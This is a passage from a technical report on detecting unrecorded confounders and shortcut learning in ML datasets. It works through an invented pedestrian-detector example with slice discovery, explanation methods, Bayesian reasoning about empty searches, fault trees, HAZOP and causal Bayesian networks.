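The equality requires that the group add no information about the label once the stable features are known. The inequality requires that each spurious feature's relation to the label differ between groups in at least one division. The two conditions are sufficient under some technical assumptions, such as that the model is flexible enough and that every feature adds some information. They are also necessary for this method, which can discard a stable feature if the equality fails and keep a spurious one if the inequality fails.

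In the pedestrian example, suppose the team knows which of two depots each car came from, and the depots are equally large. At one depot, firmware B produced 90% of the pedestrian images and 10% of the empty ones. At the other it produced 70% and 30%, so the pooled figures are still 80% and 20%. The firmware's relation to the label changes between depots, while pedestrians look the same at both, so comparing the depots could reveal that the firmware is an unstable predictor of the label.

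The recording date might not satisfy the inequality. If every car received the update on the same night, each period contains only one firmware version. If the share of pedestrian scenes was also constant before and after the update, the date adds no information about the label beyond what the firmware version provides, and the inequality fails. Auditing the date could still alert the team to the problem, but this method could not resolve it.

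The team also can't construct Z from the data it already has. Lin and colleagues prove that the equality fails when the division encodes the label, the image and label together, or the identity of each sample. EIIL is one such case, because it in effect gives each sample its own weight.

Other metadata can partly replace a missing column. In one experiment, models learned to recognize smiling in photographs of celebrities, where the researchers had made smiling correlate with gender. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test condition. Without using the gender column, the *ZIN* method matched that with one other annotation, such as whether the person looked young, and reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender column, reached 75.0%. This is a good argument for recording facts about each sample that are easy to collect, even when nobody suspects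 that they are confounders.

### Grouping a model's errors

If there is no useful Z, a team can start from the model's mistakes and use error slice discovery to look for groups of similar samples on which the model does unusually badly. The pedestrian detector missed 48 people in the test set, 40 of them in firmware A images. If a tool could group those 40 misses, an engineer might notice that the images all look slightly soft.

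Most tools of this kind represent each image as a list of numbers taken from a trained network. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several of them. GEORGE clusters the samples within each class, and Spotlight looks for dense regions where the model's loss is high. Neither explains what the samples in a group have in common. Domino uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space, so it can also retrieve a phrase that fits each group.

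Konforti and colleagues warn that such a phrase comes from a separate model and may have little to do with why the audited model failed. Their own tool avoids this by requiring a network that first predicts a set of named concepts and then derives its answer from them. The tool clusters the errors by which concepts were predicted wrongly, and it recovered well-known biases better than earlier methods did. Its explanations are closer to how the model reaches its answer, but they can only use concepts on the list, so a tool applied to a network with concepts such as "person", "bicycle" and "wet road" cannot attribute an error to the firmware.

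*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) widens the search by using reports or metadata along with the images. A report may mention a factor that has no column of its own, but only if someone wrote it down.

Error clustering can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut causes errors in the test set. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that many detection methods assume that a shortcut is easier to learn than the real task and that some samples lack the shortcut. If firmware B had produced every pedestrian image, the test set would contain no pedestrian images from firmware A for the network to miss. The correlation would then be at its most dangerous, but no errors would reveal it. Clustering also requires the representation to retain the firmware's trace, which is not guaranteed.

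### What explanation methods have found

A network that makes few errors can still rely on the wrong feature, so another approach is to examine how it reaches its answers. Early demonstrations were encouraging. In one, a heatmap showed that a classifier was using snow to recognize wolves. But the researchers who looked at that heatmap could recognize that snow was a problem. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user does not know what to look for.

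Researchers tested heatmaps of influential pixels, scores for how much a named concept affects a prediction, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The tasks used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one class of each training set, the researchers planted a signal: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as dependent on the signal if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class.

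When the researchers knew the signal and examined images that contained it, the heatmaps and concept scores picked out the tag and the stripes but did poorly on the blur. To imitate a user who did not know the signal, the researchers compared explanations of dependent and clean networks on images without it. For the tag, neither the concept scores nor the rankings differed significantly. The heatmaps did differ, sometimes considerably, but seeing the difference requires a clean network for comparison, which an engineer with an unknown confounder doesn't have.

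The heatmaps also produced false alarms. On the hand X-rays, heatmaps for networks that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to a map marking only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Heatmaps for clean networks shown the same tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could easily conclude that a clean network was using the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. People who saw explanations of a dependent network but were not warned about possible spurious signals gave a median rating of 3, whichever explanation they saw. People who saw only the predictions gave a median of 4. The explanations may therefore have made people a little more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the network. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw concept scores gave a median below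 3.

Looking at heatmaps one at a time is also slow. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters large numbers of them, so that each group may correspond to a different way the model reaches its decisions. A person then judges whether any group reflects a shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested whether SpRAy could recover the value of a known confounder for each image in nine versions of five image datasets.

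The test was deliberately hard. Eight of the nine versions had only 1,000 images, and as few as 10 images in a class broke the correlation. SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine. It worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures of squares, where the confounder was background brightness. On photographs of faces with a watermark whose opacity correlated with smiling, it assigned 30 non-smiling faces to the rare group with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. Where gender correlated with blond hair, it produced no usable labels, although the networks' accuracy in the worst group was only about 40%.

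Even the successes depended on already knowing the confounder. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then outlined the clusters by eye. They doubt that someone who did not know what the confounder was, or whether there was one, could have reproduced their results.

The study also found two confounders that nobody had planned. In a set of tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of the image and appeared in only one class. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped faces by background color. Both made the intended confounder harder to find, and there were no labels for measuring how well SpRAy had identified them. A team with no particular confounder in mind, though, would be searching for unexpected features like the black bar.

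Some newer methods also group heatmaps but solve a different problem. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compare the audited network with two others, one trained to predict a sensitive attribute and one trained on data balanced for it. This can show where in the image a suspected shortcut lies and which images it affects. Training both comparison networks requires the attribute's values, so the method can't be used for a factor that was never recorded.

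### Creating metadata afterwards

When a factor was never recorded, a team can try to create a field for it. Language models can propose confounders from a description of how the data were collected, much as a human reviewer would. They can also read the samples and describe their contents, and an audit can then use each description as a new field.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for unrecorded factors in the training data of text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false. Running the program on the whole dataset creates a column, and a statistical test shows whether the column is associated with a label. The association must also appear in a separate part of the data. Finally, a language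 model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's answer changes.

They first applied it to a dataset of sentence pairs, where a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The pipeline selected 10 patterns, including biases that earlier researchers had already documented. The editing test confirmed that one classifier, BERT, relied on nine of them and another, RoBERTa, on six. One pattern raised the odds of a label about tenfold, yet neither classifier relied on it.

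The nine-out-of-ten figure measures how many of the tool's findings were real, not how many confounders it missed. A dataset of online comments that people had annotated for eight demographic identities gives a better idea of what it misses. Without using the annotations, the tool found patterns that recovered six of the eight identities, missing "male" and "female". The ten highest-ranked single words from a simpler statistical method recovered none.

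*UNMASK* also reports an ambiguous empty result. Its pipeline tested 95 candidate patterns in one set of preference data and found none that were significant. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether the data had no surface pattern or had one that their code could not express. A shift in topic or style, for example, is hard to write as a true-or-false rule.

For images, *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses captions to find such factors. A captioning model describes every picture, a language model extracts the things mentioned, and the tool merges synonyms such as "TV" and "television". It then checks whether any of these things is unusually common among the pictures that a vision-language model ranks highest for a query. In a search of face images for "good", smiling people were unusually common among one model's top results. A team could adapt this method to compare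 captions of images with and without pedestrians.

Captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that a certain kind of mistake does limited harm. Let α be the probability that the captioner mentions a thing that is present, and β the probability that it mentions the thing when it is absent. If Δ is the difference in how common the thing is between two sets of images, the expected difference in the captions is:

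Δ_observed = (α − β) × Δ_true

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as 10. The difference shrinks but keeps its direction as long as the captioner does better than chance.

The formula also shows that the method cannot detect a factor that captions never mention. No ordinary captioner would write "sharpened by firmware B", so α and β are both zero, and so is the observed difference, however strong the true one is. The derivation also assumes that α and β are the same for both sets of images. If a captioner mentions crosswalks more readily when a person is standing nearby, it can create a false difference or hide a real one.

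In tests on four datasets, the tool's findings predicted fairly well which pictures a model would rank highest, with an average AUC of 0.93 over 16 findings. Of 15 associations found in one set of faces, 14 had the same direction in another set. These results suggest that the reported associations are mostly real. As with the sentence pairs, they do not show how many others the tool missed.

A team that can name the factor can do better by predicting its missing values. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) predict missing metadata from medical images, using a small set of images with known values to calibrate the predictions. Across eye, skin and chest images, they found performance gaps that were not visible in the available metadata. If the carmaker could still establish the firmware version for a few hundred images, it could train a predictor and estimate the version for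 the rest. As with detectability, it would have to check the predictions separately for pedestrian and empty images.

### The value of an empty search

A search that finds no confounder is evidence against one only to the extent that the tool would have found it. A team can estimate how likely the tool is to find one by planting artifacts and counting how many it detects.

Suppose the team builds 40 test datasets, 20 with one planted artifact each and 20 with none. The tool finds 14 of the artifacts, a hit rate of 70%, and reports nothing for the other six. It also raises a false alarm on two of the 20 clean datasets, or 10%. Now the team runs it on the real pedestrian data and it reports nothing. If the team had put the probability of a harmful unrecorded confounder at 30% before the search, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

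0.30 × (1 − 0.70) / [0.30 × (1 − 0.70) + 0.70 × (1 − 0.10)] = 0.09 / 0.72 = 12.5%

The 0.09 is the probability that a confounder exists and the tool misses it. The 0.72 is the total probability of an empty result, including the much more likely case in which there is no confounder. The search is worth doing because an empty result cuts the probability of a confounder by more than half, but the remaining one-in-eight chance is high for a braking system.

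The result depends heavily on the hit rate:

| Hit rate | Probability of a confounder after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% |
| 70% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 10% | 30% |

In the last row, the tool reports something just as often without a confounder as with one, so the absence of a report is not evidence either way. Twenty planted artifacts give only a rough estimate of the hit rate. With 14 found, a 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, which would put the remaining probability anywhere from about 6% to 20%. The starting figure of 30% is even less certain, because a team rarely has more than a few past projects to base it on.

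Running more tools helps less than one might expect if they all miss the same kind of factor. Suppose the 30% consists of 15% for something a caption could name, such as the type of road, and 15% for a processing trace that captions never mention. For simplicity, assume that at most one of them is present. If a search that detects nameable factors 70% of the time finds nothing, the probability of a nameable factor falls to 5.6%, while that of a processing trace rises to 16.7%. Further caption-based searches could rule out nameable factors entirely, but the probability of a trace would still be 17.6%.

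Published tools rarely come with a hit rate for this kind of calculation. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) does give one for JANUS, a procedure that checks whether a language model makes more errors on examples with a given property. The properties come from a fixed list, so JANUS does not search for unnamed factors. But any tool that looks for groups of errors faces the same statistical problem and must also find the groups.

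JANUS compares each difference in error rates with the differences that arise when the property's values are shuffled at random, then checks the surviving patterns on separate examples. It confirmed none of the 48 properties it tested on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues then ran simulations with the same sample sizes and planted one property that raised the error rate. When the increase was 10 percentage points, JANUS confirmed the property in 3.7% of the simulations for one benchmark and 1.5% for the other. For JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time, the increase had to be roughly 36 points for the first benchmark and 46 for the second.

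For a pattern of 10 points, these hit rates are at most barely higher than the procedure's false-alarm rates, so a prior of 30% would stay at about 30% after either empty audit. The researchers say that their results cannot rule out real differences of this size. Larger test sets would help a great deal, since 265 questions is a very small sample by the standards of automated driving.

### Why planted artifacts may be easier to find

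The calculation with the pedestrian data assumed that the tool finds real confounders as often as planted ones, which is probably optimistic. People can only plant artifacts they have thought of, and someone who has thought of a hospital tag can usually recognize one in a search result. The unrecorded confounders that matter most are the ones nobody thought of, so people are probably less likely to recognize them.

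Planted artifacts also tend to be simple and uniform, like the watermark in G-AUDIT's calibration. Zhang et al. (2025) observe in *GH-ESD* that benchmarks for error clustering mostly use whole-image classification and simplified spurious correlations, such as birds on land or water backgrounds. A real difference between two clinics may instead combine a camera, a color tone and a habit of placing rulers in the picture, each present only some of the time.

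A slightly more complex confounder can be harder to find. The watermark in the original demonstration of SpRAy was either present or absent. Delzer and Bender gave every face a watermark and varied only its opacity, and the method did much worse than they expected. The very small number of exceptions in their data may explain part of the difference.

Researchers who plant an artifact also know when they have found it, so they can keep adjusting the settings until it appears. A team with an unknown confounder doesn't know when to stop. One remedy is to have one group plant the artifacts and another search for them without knowing what they are or how many there are. The planted set should include weak and diffuse traces, such as light recompression or a slight change in sharpening, because a tool that finds only tags and watermarks may miss the traces left by firmware.

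Planted artifacts can be easier or harder to find than real ones. The black bar in the tissue images stood out more than the stain color the researchers were trying to recover, but nearly every explanation method failed to detect the planted blur. A hit rate from planted artifacts could therefore be too high or too low for a particular dataset. It helps to also run the tool on the team's older datasets in which a confounder was discovered only later. Those cases are still a favorable sample because they include only the confounders that somebody eventually found.

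## Using fault trees to list possible confounders

Search tools look through the data for traces that a confounder might have left. With a fault tree, a team instead works back from an unwanted event to its possible causes. The tree can include a factor even if the dataset has no field for it and no caption would mention it, as long as somebody on the team can explain how it might lead to the event.

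### How a fault tree works

The unwanted event at the top of the diagram is called the top event, and gates connect it to its possible causes. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the causes below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all the causes below it happen. The branches end in leaves, also called basic events, which the team does not break down further.

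*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) describes an emergency system with two controllers that share a power supply but have separate sensors. One working controller is enough to send the emergency signal, and Adee treats controller failures as negligible. The signal therefore fails if the power fails or both sensors fail. In the fault tree, an OR gate under the top event has two inputs, the power failure and an AND gate that joins the two sensor failures.

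A cut set is a set of leaves that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every leaf in it is necessary. The emergency system's two minimal cut sets are the power failure alone and the failure of both sensors. A power failure plus one sensor failure is also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the power failure is enough by itself.

If the leaves are independent, the probability of the top event follows from the gates:

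P(signal fails) = P(A) × P(B) + P(power) − P(A) × P(B) × P(power)

Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of failing and the power supply has a 0.1% chance. The signal then has about a 0.11% chance of failing. The power supply is a tenth as likely to fail as either sensor, but it adds ten times as much to the signal's chance of failing as the two sensors together, because it can cause the failure alone. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) calls AND gates a safety feature because several conditions must hold before anything goes wrong.

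### A tree for the firmware example

The fault tree in this example is invented, like the pedestrian dataset. Its top event is that the released network misses a pedestrian because of a shortcut. A factor can cause this only if four conditions hold: it correlates with the label in the data, it is visible in the input, this correlation changes in operation, and no test catches the problem before release.

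The team can sort the candidate factors by origin, using OR gates, and give each candidate its own AND gate. Only the firmware branch appears in full here:

- Missed pedestrian caused by a shortcut (OR)
  - Site (OR): depot, type of road
  - Sensor (OR)
    - Dirt on the windshield (AND)
    - Firmware version (AND)
      - Firmware B produced most of the pedestrian images and few of the empty ones
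      - The firmware leaves a trace in the pixels
      - Firmware A is more common on the road than in the pedestrian images
      - No test reports results by firmware version
  - Schedule (OR): season, time of day
  - Selection (OR): the way images entered the dataset
  - Labeling (OR): annotator, labeling tool
  - Processing (OR): export script, compression

A smaller tree, with a single AND gate at the top and a list of factors under each condition, would mix up the factors. With one candidate from each of the six origins, the first three conditions could combine in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and only six of these concern a single factor. One of the others combines a depot that tracks the label, a firmware trace in the pixels and a change of season in operation. That is not a shortcut, because a different factor meets each condition.

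The four firmware leaves form a minimal cut set, so the team can block this path by removing any one of them. It could collect equal numbers of pedestrian and empty images with each version, or break the test results down by version and fix any problems it finds. It could also try to remove the trace by processing all the images again, but it is hard to confirm that the trace is gone. In the skin-lesion audit, for example, a network could still recover the original image size after resizing.

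The carmaker could remove the third leaf by releasing the system only to cars with firmware B, but the network would then miss few pedestrians and raise far more false alarms than the test suggested. Unnecessary braking is a different top event and needs its own tree, in which firmware B is the dangerous version. A team that considered only missed pedestrians would draw one tree, block the path, and make unnecessary braking worse.

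The AND gate also simplifies what happens in training by treating the failure as certain once all four conditions hold. A real network may never learn the shortcut, as happened with one strong pattern in the *UNMASK* experiments. Assuming that the network learns every available shortcut is the cautious choice when nobody can test it.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) recommends that analysts also consider exacerbating factors, which make safety measures less effective. For example, a missing metadata field makes the link between firmware and label much harder to find, although it does not create the link.

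### Turning leaves into fields, tests and assumptions

The fault tree is most useful for producing a list of tasks. For each leaf, the team first checks whether it can record or recover the factor's value. If so, the team adds a metadata field for it. If not, there may be a test that does not need the value. If there is no such test, the team states its assumption about the factor in the safety argument.

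| Origin | Possible confounder | Field to record | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | One depot's cars drove mostly in the town center and had lower cameras | Depot, position, camera height | Train on one depot's images and test on the other's |
| Sensor | Firmware B produced most of the pedestrian images | Firmware version of each frame | Compare miss rates by version |
| Schedule | Late filming captured a lower sun as well as more pedestrians | Date and time | Compare pedestrian and empty images from the same week |
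| Selection | Drivers saved the pedestrian clips by hand, at higher video quality | Reason for keeping the frame | Collect both classes in the same way and test again |
| Labeling | Annotators overlook people in dark frames, so darkness tracks "no pedestrian" | Annotator and tool version | Relabel a random sample of dark frames |
| Processing | Two export scripts compressed the two classes differently | Script version and settings | Export everything again from the raw files with one script |

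Several of these tests work without the field. Exporting all the images again with one script removes a difference in compression even if nobody knows which script produced which file. Relabeling dark frames requires only the frames. But comparing miss rates by firmware version requires a record of the version.

A single branch can need all three treatments. The link between firmware and label becomes a field, because the team can count images once it has the version. The firmware's trace in the pixels becomes a test of detectability. The mix of versions on the road becomes an assumption about cars that the company has not yet sold. The team might write "released vehicles run only firmware A or B". The software department can check that statement before each update, since releasing a firmware C would make it false.

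Dirt on the windshield is harder to deal with, because the team can't recover which images it affected. The team could write down the assumption that dirt was equally common in images with and without pedestrians. There is little evidence for this, but writing it down lets a reviewer object, perhaps because the drivers who filmed in town centers also tended to park outside, where windshields get dirtier. The team could then photograph the windshield at the start of each shift in the next round of collection.

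The team should draw the fault tree early because a field that is easy to record before the first drive can be impossible to recover a year later. Abbaspour and colleagues place the structuring of metadata in the dataset's design phase, before collection. They also list design as one of the two phases for which fault trees are suitable. A tree drawn during design can still change what the cars log. If the team draws it after training, most of its leaves will become assumptions.

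### Other hazard analyses for datasets

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends safety analyses of a dataset's requirements, design and implementation. They describe four methods, including fault trees. The firmware examples in this table are illustrations:

| Method | Procedure | Firmware example | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Apply guidewords such as "no" or "less" to the data | "More": more pedestrian images from firmware B than from A | Labor-intensive and qualitative |
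| Fault tree analysis | Work back from a hazard to its causes | The tree above | Needs a hazard defined in advance |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | List how each part or step could fail, and the effects | The car does not save its update log | Can miss interactions between failures |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Look for unsafe control actions in a system of people and machines | Engineers release an update without telling the film crew | Produces many scenarios and depends on experts |

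In *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023) applied HAZOP guidewords to the training data of a system that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of hypertension. They chose HAZOP over fault trees because they preferred to start from problems in the data and work forward to their effects. The guideword "part of" led them to patients whose body mass index was missing, and "early" combined with "more" led them to measurements that were out of date by the time of the diagnosis. For each problem they listed causes, effects on patients and countermeasures. One countermeasure was to record body mass index in future data, which shows that guidewords, like fault trees, can produce metadata requirements.

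The study also shows how much a team may have to leave out. The database had more than 14,000 kinds of clinical record, too many to analyze individually. The researchers kept 20 that were frequent and related to diabetes, ranked them by their importance to a trained model, and published the analysis for the highest-ranked one, body mass index. This is a sensible way to find medically important features, but it works poorly for confounders, which may be rare or have no obvious connection to the disease. Ryan Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of features might have revealed a pattern that nobody had considered.

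They did not interpret the guideword "as well as", which in a HAZOP usually means that something extra accompanies the intended thing. This is arguably the guideword closest to a confounder. A team could complete the sentence "the pedestrian images contain a pedestrian as well as ...", and then do the same for the empty images. Possible answers include a low sun, a town center and firmware B. Choosing guidewords for a new purpose is normal practice. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) chose guidewords for perception systems and illustrated their choice with a partial analysis of a road vehicle.

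FMEA usually ends in a score for each failure, the product of ratings for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, a non-robust model scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest score in the example, while improper input scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. Most of the difference comes from the detection rating. An unrecorded confounder would also be hard to detect, but the team would first have to list it, and FMEA makes that difficult because neither step failed. The firmware update worked as intended and it was reasonable to film pedestrians late in the project, so the problem came only from the combination.

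STPA suits that kind of problem better because the analysts look at how decisions interact. In the firmware example, one group decided when to update the cars and another decided what to film, and they shared no information. An analyst who drew both groups in one diagram would have a fair chance of noticing that they weren't communicating. The remedy might be a rule that nobody updates the cars during a collection campaign without telling the people who plan it.

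The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) covers all kinds of safety-related data, from railway signal layouts to training images. It lists 24 properties of data, such as integrity, timeliness and traceability, and treats the loss of a property as a potential hazard. None of them is about an unwanted association between a label and another factor, but the guidance does require teams to consider missing, hidden and obscured data, analyze the behavior that could result, and assess the impact. These requirements would cover a missing firmware column. The guidance also calls for analyzing how failures in key data properties could lead to safety risks, and marks this as an area for further development.

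None of these publications describes a method built specifically for confounders. A team that wants one has to adapt a general method, and may do best to combine two. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines a HAZOP with a fault tree for an autonomous underwater vehicle. It uses the HAZOP to find hazards and chains of events, then joins the chains with gates so that each becomes one path in the tree. A data team could likewise use HAZOP guidewords to propose factors and the four-part AND gate to work out what to do about each of them.

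### When leaves share a cause

The simple formulas for the gates assume that the leaves are independent, and the leaves of a confounder tree rarely are. Suppose the team makes these estimates for an unfamiliar factor:

| Condition | Estimate on its own | Estimate given the conditions above it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the label | 10% | 10% |
| Visible in the input | 50% | 50% |
| Association changes in operation | 20% | 80% |
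| No test catches it | 20% | 90% |

Multiplying the first column gives 0.2%, and multiplying the second gives 3.6%, which is 18 times as much. The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons for the conditional estimates to be higher. An update in the middle of a project can create the correlation and also make it likely that customers' cars will run a different mix of versions. And if nobody thinks of the firmware, nobody will balance it during collection or test for it afterwards. That one oversight makes two of the four leaves true, so the AND gate protects much less than it seems to.

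Fault tree analysts have a partial remedy called a beta factor, the share of failures that come from a common cause. It works best for similar parts with a failure history, such as two pumps of the same model. A late firmware update and a gap in the test plan have no such history.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, argue for a different kind of diagram, the causal Bayesian network. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. One cause can have several effects, and variables can have more than two values. Analysts can also say that a set of conditions usually, rather than always, leads to a failure.

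Their simplest example of confounding has three variables: the weather, the light on an object, and whether a camera-based detector misses it. The weather affects both of the others. The probabilities are illustrative and do not come from a real system. They lead to these miss rates:

| Light level | Miss rate when the light happens to be at this level | Miss rate if someone sets the light to this level |
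|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.85% |

Bright light looks best in the middle column because it usually comes with sunshine, and the detector works better in sunshine anyway. The last column keeps the weather as it is and changes only the light, where bright light is the worst of the three. An engineer who relied on the middle column might add a step that brightens every image. In the example, this raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, whereas shifting images toward medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

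A fault tree with independent leaves cannot represent this mistake, because it does not distinguish between observing a condition and creating it. The firmware example has the same structure, with the filming schedule in place of the weather. "Firmware B produced most of the pedestrian images" is just a leaf in the fault tree. If the engineer drew a causal network instead, arrows would run from the schedule to both the firmware version and the presence of pedestrians, showing why the two were related and helping the engineer see what else the schedule might have changed.

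Gansch and colleagues also compared the two methods on an invented perception system with two sensors. The fault tree treated heavy occlusion (most of the object is hidden) and dense traffic as independent. The network accounted for objects being hidden more often in dense traffic, which also impairs the second sensor. On a standard measure of how strongly each condition affects the top event, occlusion ranked third of four in the tree and first in the network. Part of that rise was due to confounding, because the measure attributed some of the harm from traffic to occlusion. The system's calculated overall miss rate was 1.33 times the rate in scenes without heavy occlusion, but only 1.20 times the rate expected if someone removed heavy occlusion and left the traffic unchanged.

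### From a causal graph to data requirements

Dense traffic and occlusion are examples of triggering conditions, which are operating circumstances that expose a system's weakness and can lead to hazardous behavior. ISO 21448, an automotive standard for hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, requires manufacturers to identify and evaluate triggering conditions. *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) describes how a causal graph of these conditions leads to requirements for data collection.

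After choosing a condition and a measure of danger, the analysts draw a graph of how the condition could lead to the danger and select a traffic situation in which this could happen. The test cars must measure every variable in the graph and collect enough data to estimate the probability tables. They must also recognize the situation while driving in order to record at the right times.

Collecting enough data can be hard. Suppose misses depend on the firmware (two versions), daylight (three levels) and road type (four types). The table then has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 combinations, 12 of them with firmware A. The 1,000 pedestrian images from firmware A would average about 83 per combination, with far fewer for the rare ones.

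The requirements are less strict if the team wants to know the effect of only one condition. It needs that condition, the outcome, and an adjustment set, meaning a group of variables that together account for the confounding. Suppose the team wants to know how much the firmware affects the miss rate, and late filming also meant shorter days. Daylight and firmware both depend on the schedule, and poor light itself causes misses. If the graph contains nothing else, the team can compare the firmware versions either at the same level of daylight or on the same filming date, so it needs only one of those two fields.

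The date is the safer choice if the graph might be incomplete. If late filming also meant dirtier windshields, comparing images from the same date would remove the effect of the dirt, which comparing images with equal daylight would not, as long as the dirt depended on the date and not on the individual car. Comparing by date only works for dates when some cars ran firmware A and others ran firmware B, so updating the cars in stages instead of all on the same night would help.

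Neurohr tried the procedure in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 900 combinations of settings. An automated car approached an intersection where a cyclist ignored the car's right of way, and Neurohr measured danger by how hard the car had to brake. An object blocking the view raised the required braking by 2.01 m/s², or 82%. Low light raised it by 0.85 m/s² compared with bright light. Heavy rain had almost no effect (−0.03 m/s²) because the simulator did not implement it. Neurohr concludes that the car failed in the simulation and that the simulation was inadequate for rain. A reader who didn't know the simulator left out rain could have taken the result as evidence that rain was harmless.

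A causal network has the same weakness as a fault tree when a factor is missing. Gansch and colleagues recommend that experts draw the arrows and that the probabilities come from data. If a factor was not recorded, there are no data to estimate its probabilities, and if nobody has thought of it, the graph has no variable for it. The network's advantage over a fault tree is that it correctly handles the relationships among known factors.

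### Why leaf probabilities are hard to defend

Engineers can often estimate well how likely a relay is to fail, because thousands of identical relays have been in service for years. But the leaf "firmware tracks the label in this dataset" is either true or false of one dataset. There is no large population of similar datasets from which to take a failure rate, so a probability for this leaf expresses somebody's degree of belief.

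If the team has recorded the firmware version, it can count the images instead of estimating a probability. The tree therefore needs expert estimates mainly for factors the team has not recorded, where the experts have very little to base them on. Gansch and colleagues warn that expert judgments of probability are prone to bias. Ryan Conmy and colleagues considered it infeasible to calculate the overall likelihood of a wrong prediction accurately, and instead looked for ways to reduce the risk at each stage.

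Small errors also multiply. The independent estimates of 10%, 50%, 20% and 20% gave a product of 0.2%. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be anywhere from 0.0125% to 3.2%, a 256-fold range, even before allowing for shared causes.

The underwater-vehicle analysis used probabilities more defensibly. It started from a tolerable risk for the top event and planned several rounds of what-if calculations to find a practical set of leaf probabilities that would meet it. These probabilities are targets for each component, and the engineers still have to show that the components meet them. For a confounder, a target might help decide how sensitive a test has to be, but using the same number in the safety argument as evidence that the risk is low would be circular.

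An incomplete tree can also make the total too low. For an OR gate, engineers often add the probabilities of the branches, which Adee notes gives an upper bound because it counts any overlap twice. But the bound covers only the branches in the tree. If six listed origins contribute 0.2% each, the sum is 1.2%, but a single unlisted factor with a probability of 3% would raise the true figure to at least 3%.

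### Branches that nobody proposed

Even for ordinary systems, Verkuil (2022), in *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data*, describes expert construction of fault trees as "resource intensive, subjective, and error-prone". Learning the tree from sensor data avoids some of these problems, but it cannot supply a branch for something that nobody recorded.

Fault trees have a symbol for an undeveloped event, which analysts leave unexplored because it seems unimportant or because they lack information. A team could add one labeled "other origin" next to site, sensor and the rest, so that reviewers know the list may be incomplete. But the team can't record a field for "other origin" or design a test for it, so it can only become an assumption.

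Trees also go out of date. Adee points out that engineers generally build a fault tree once and rarely revise it with new test data, although the environment keeps changing. E-scooters, for example, were not part of road traffic a decade before Adee's thesis. The company would need to revise a tree for the pedestrian dataset whenever it changed a camera, a supplier or an export script, and whenever cars in operation revealed a new triggering condition.

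The *Data Safety Guidance* describes a 2020 HAZOP in which a team used the guidance's own guidewords and still missed some failure modes. The facilitator realized that the team had not considered system overload. It had considered what happens when a system detects and rejects bad data, but not what happens if the rejections continue for a long time. The guidance mentions these omissions when discussing "Goldilocks", the property of having neither too much data nor too little. The Safety-Critical Systems Club introduced that property in an earlier edition, along with a new guideword, "insufficient". Later teams therefore have a better list, but the omissions were found only because one person noticed them, and a facilitator with a different background might not have.

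## Expert review and the candidates it misses

A data team can depend less on one observant person by asking several people who know different parts of the project to name candidate confounders. Elicitation is a structured procedure for doing this.

In the pedestrian example, an engineer installed the firmware update and probably wrote release notes, but the people who planned the filming had no reason to read them.

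### Who takes part and what they inspect

A review of the pedestrian data might involve these people (the factors in the last column are invented):

| Reviewer | Material to inspect | A factor this person might name |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or film crew | Route plans, shift logs, filming instructions | Crews stopped filming empty streets once they had enough |
| Sensor engineer | Release notes, repair records, raw files | The firmware update, a replaced lens |
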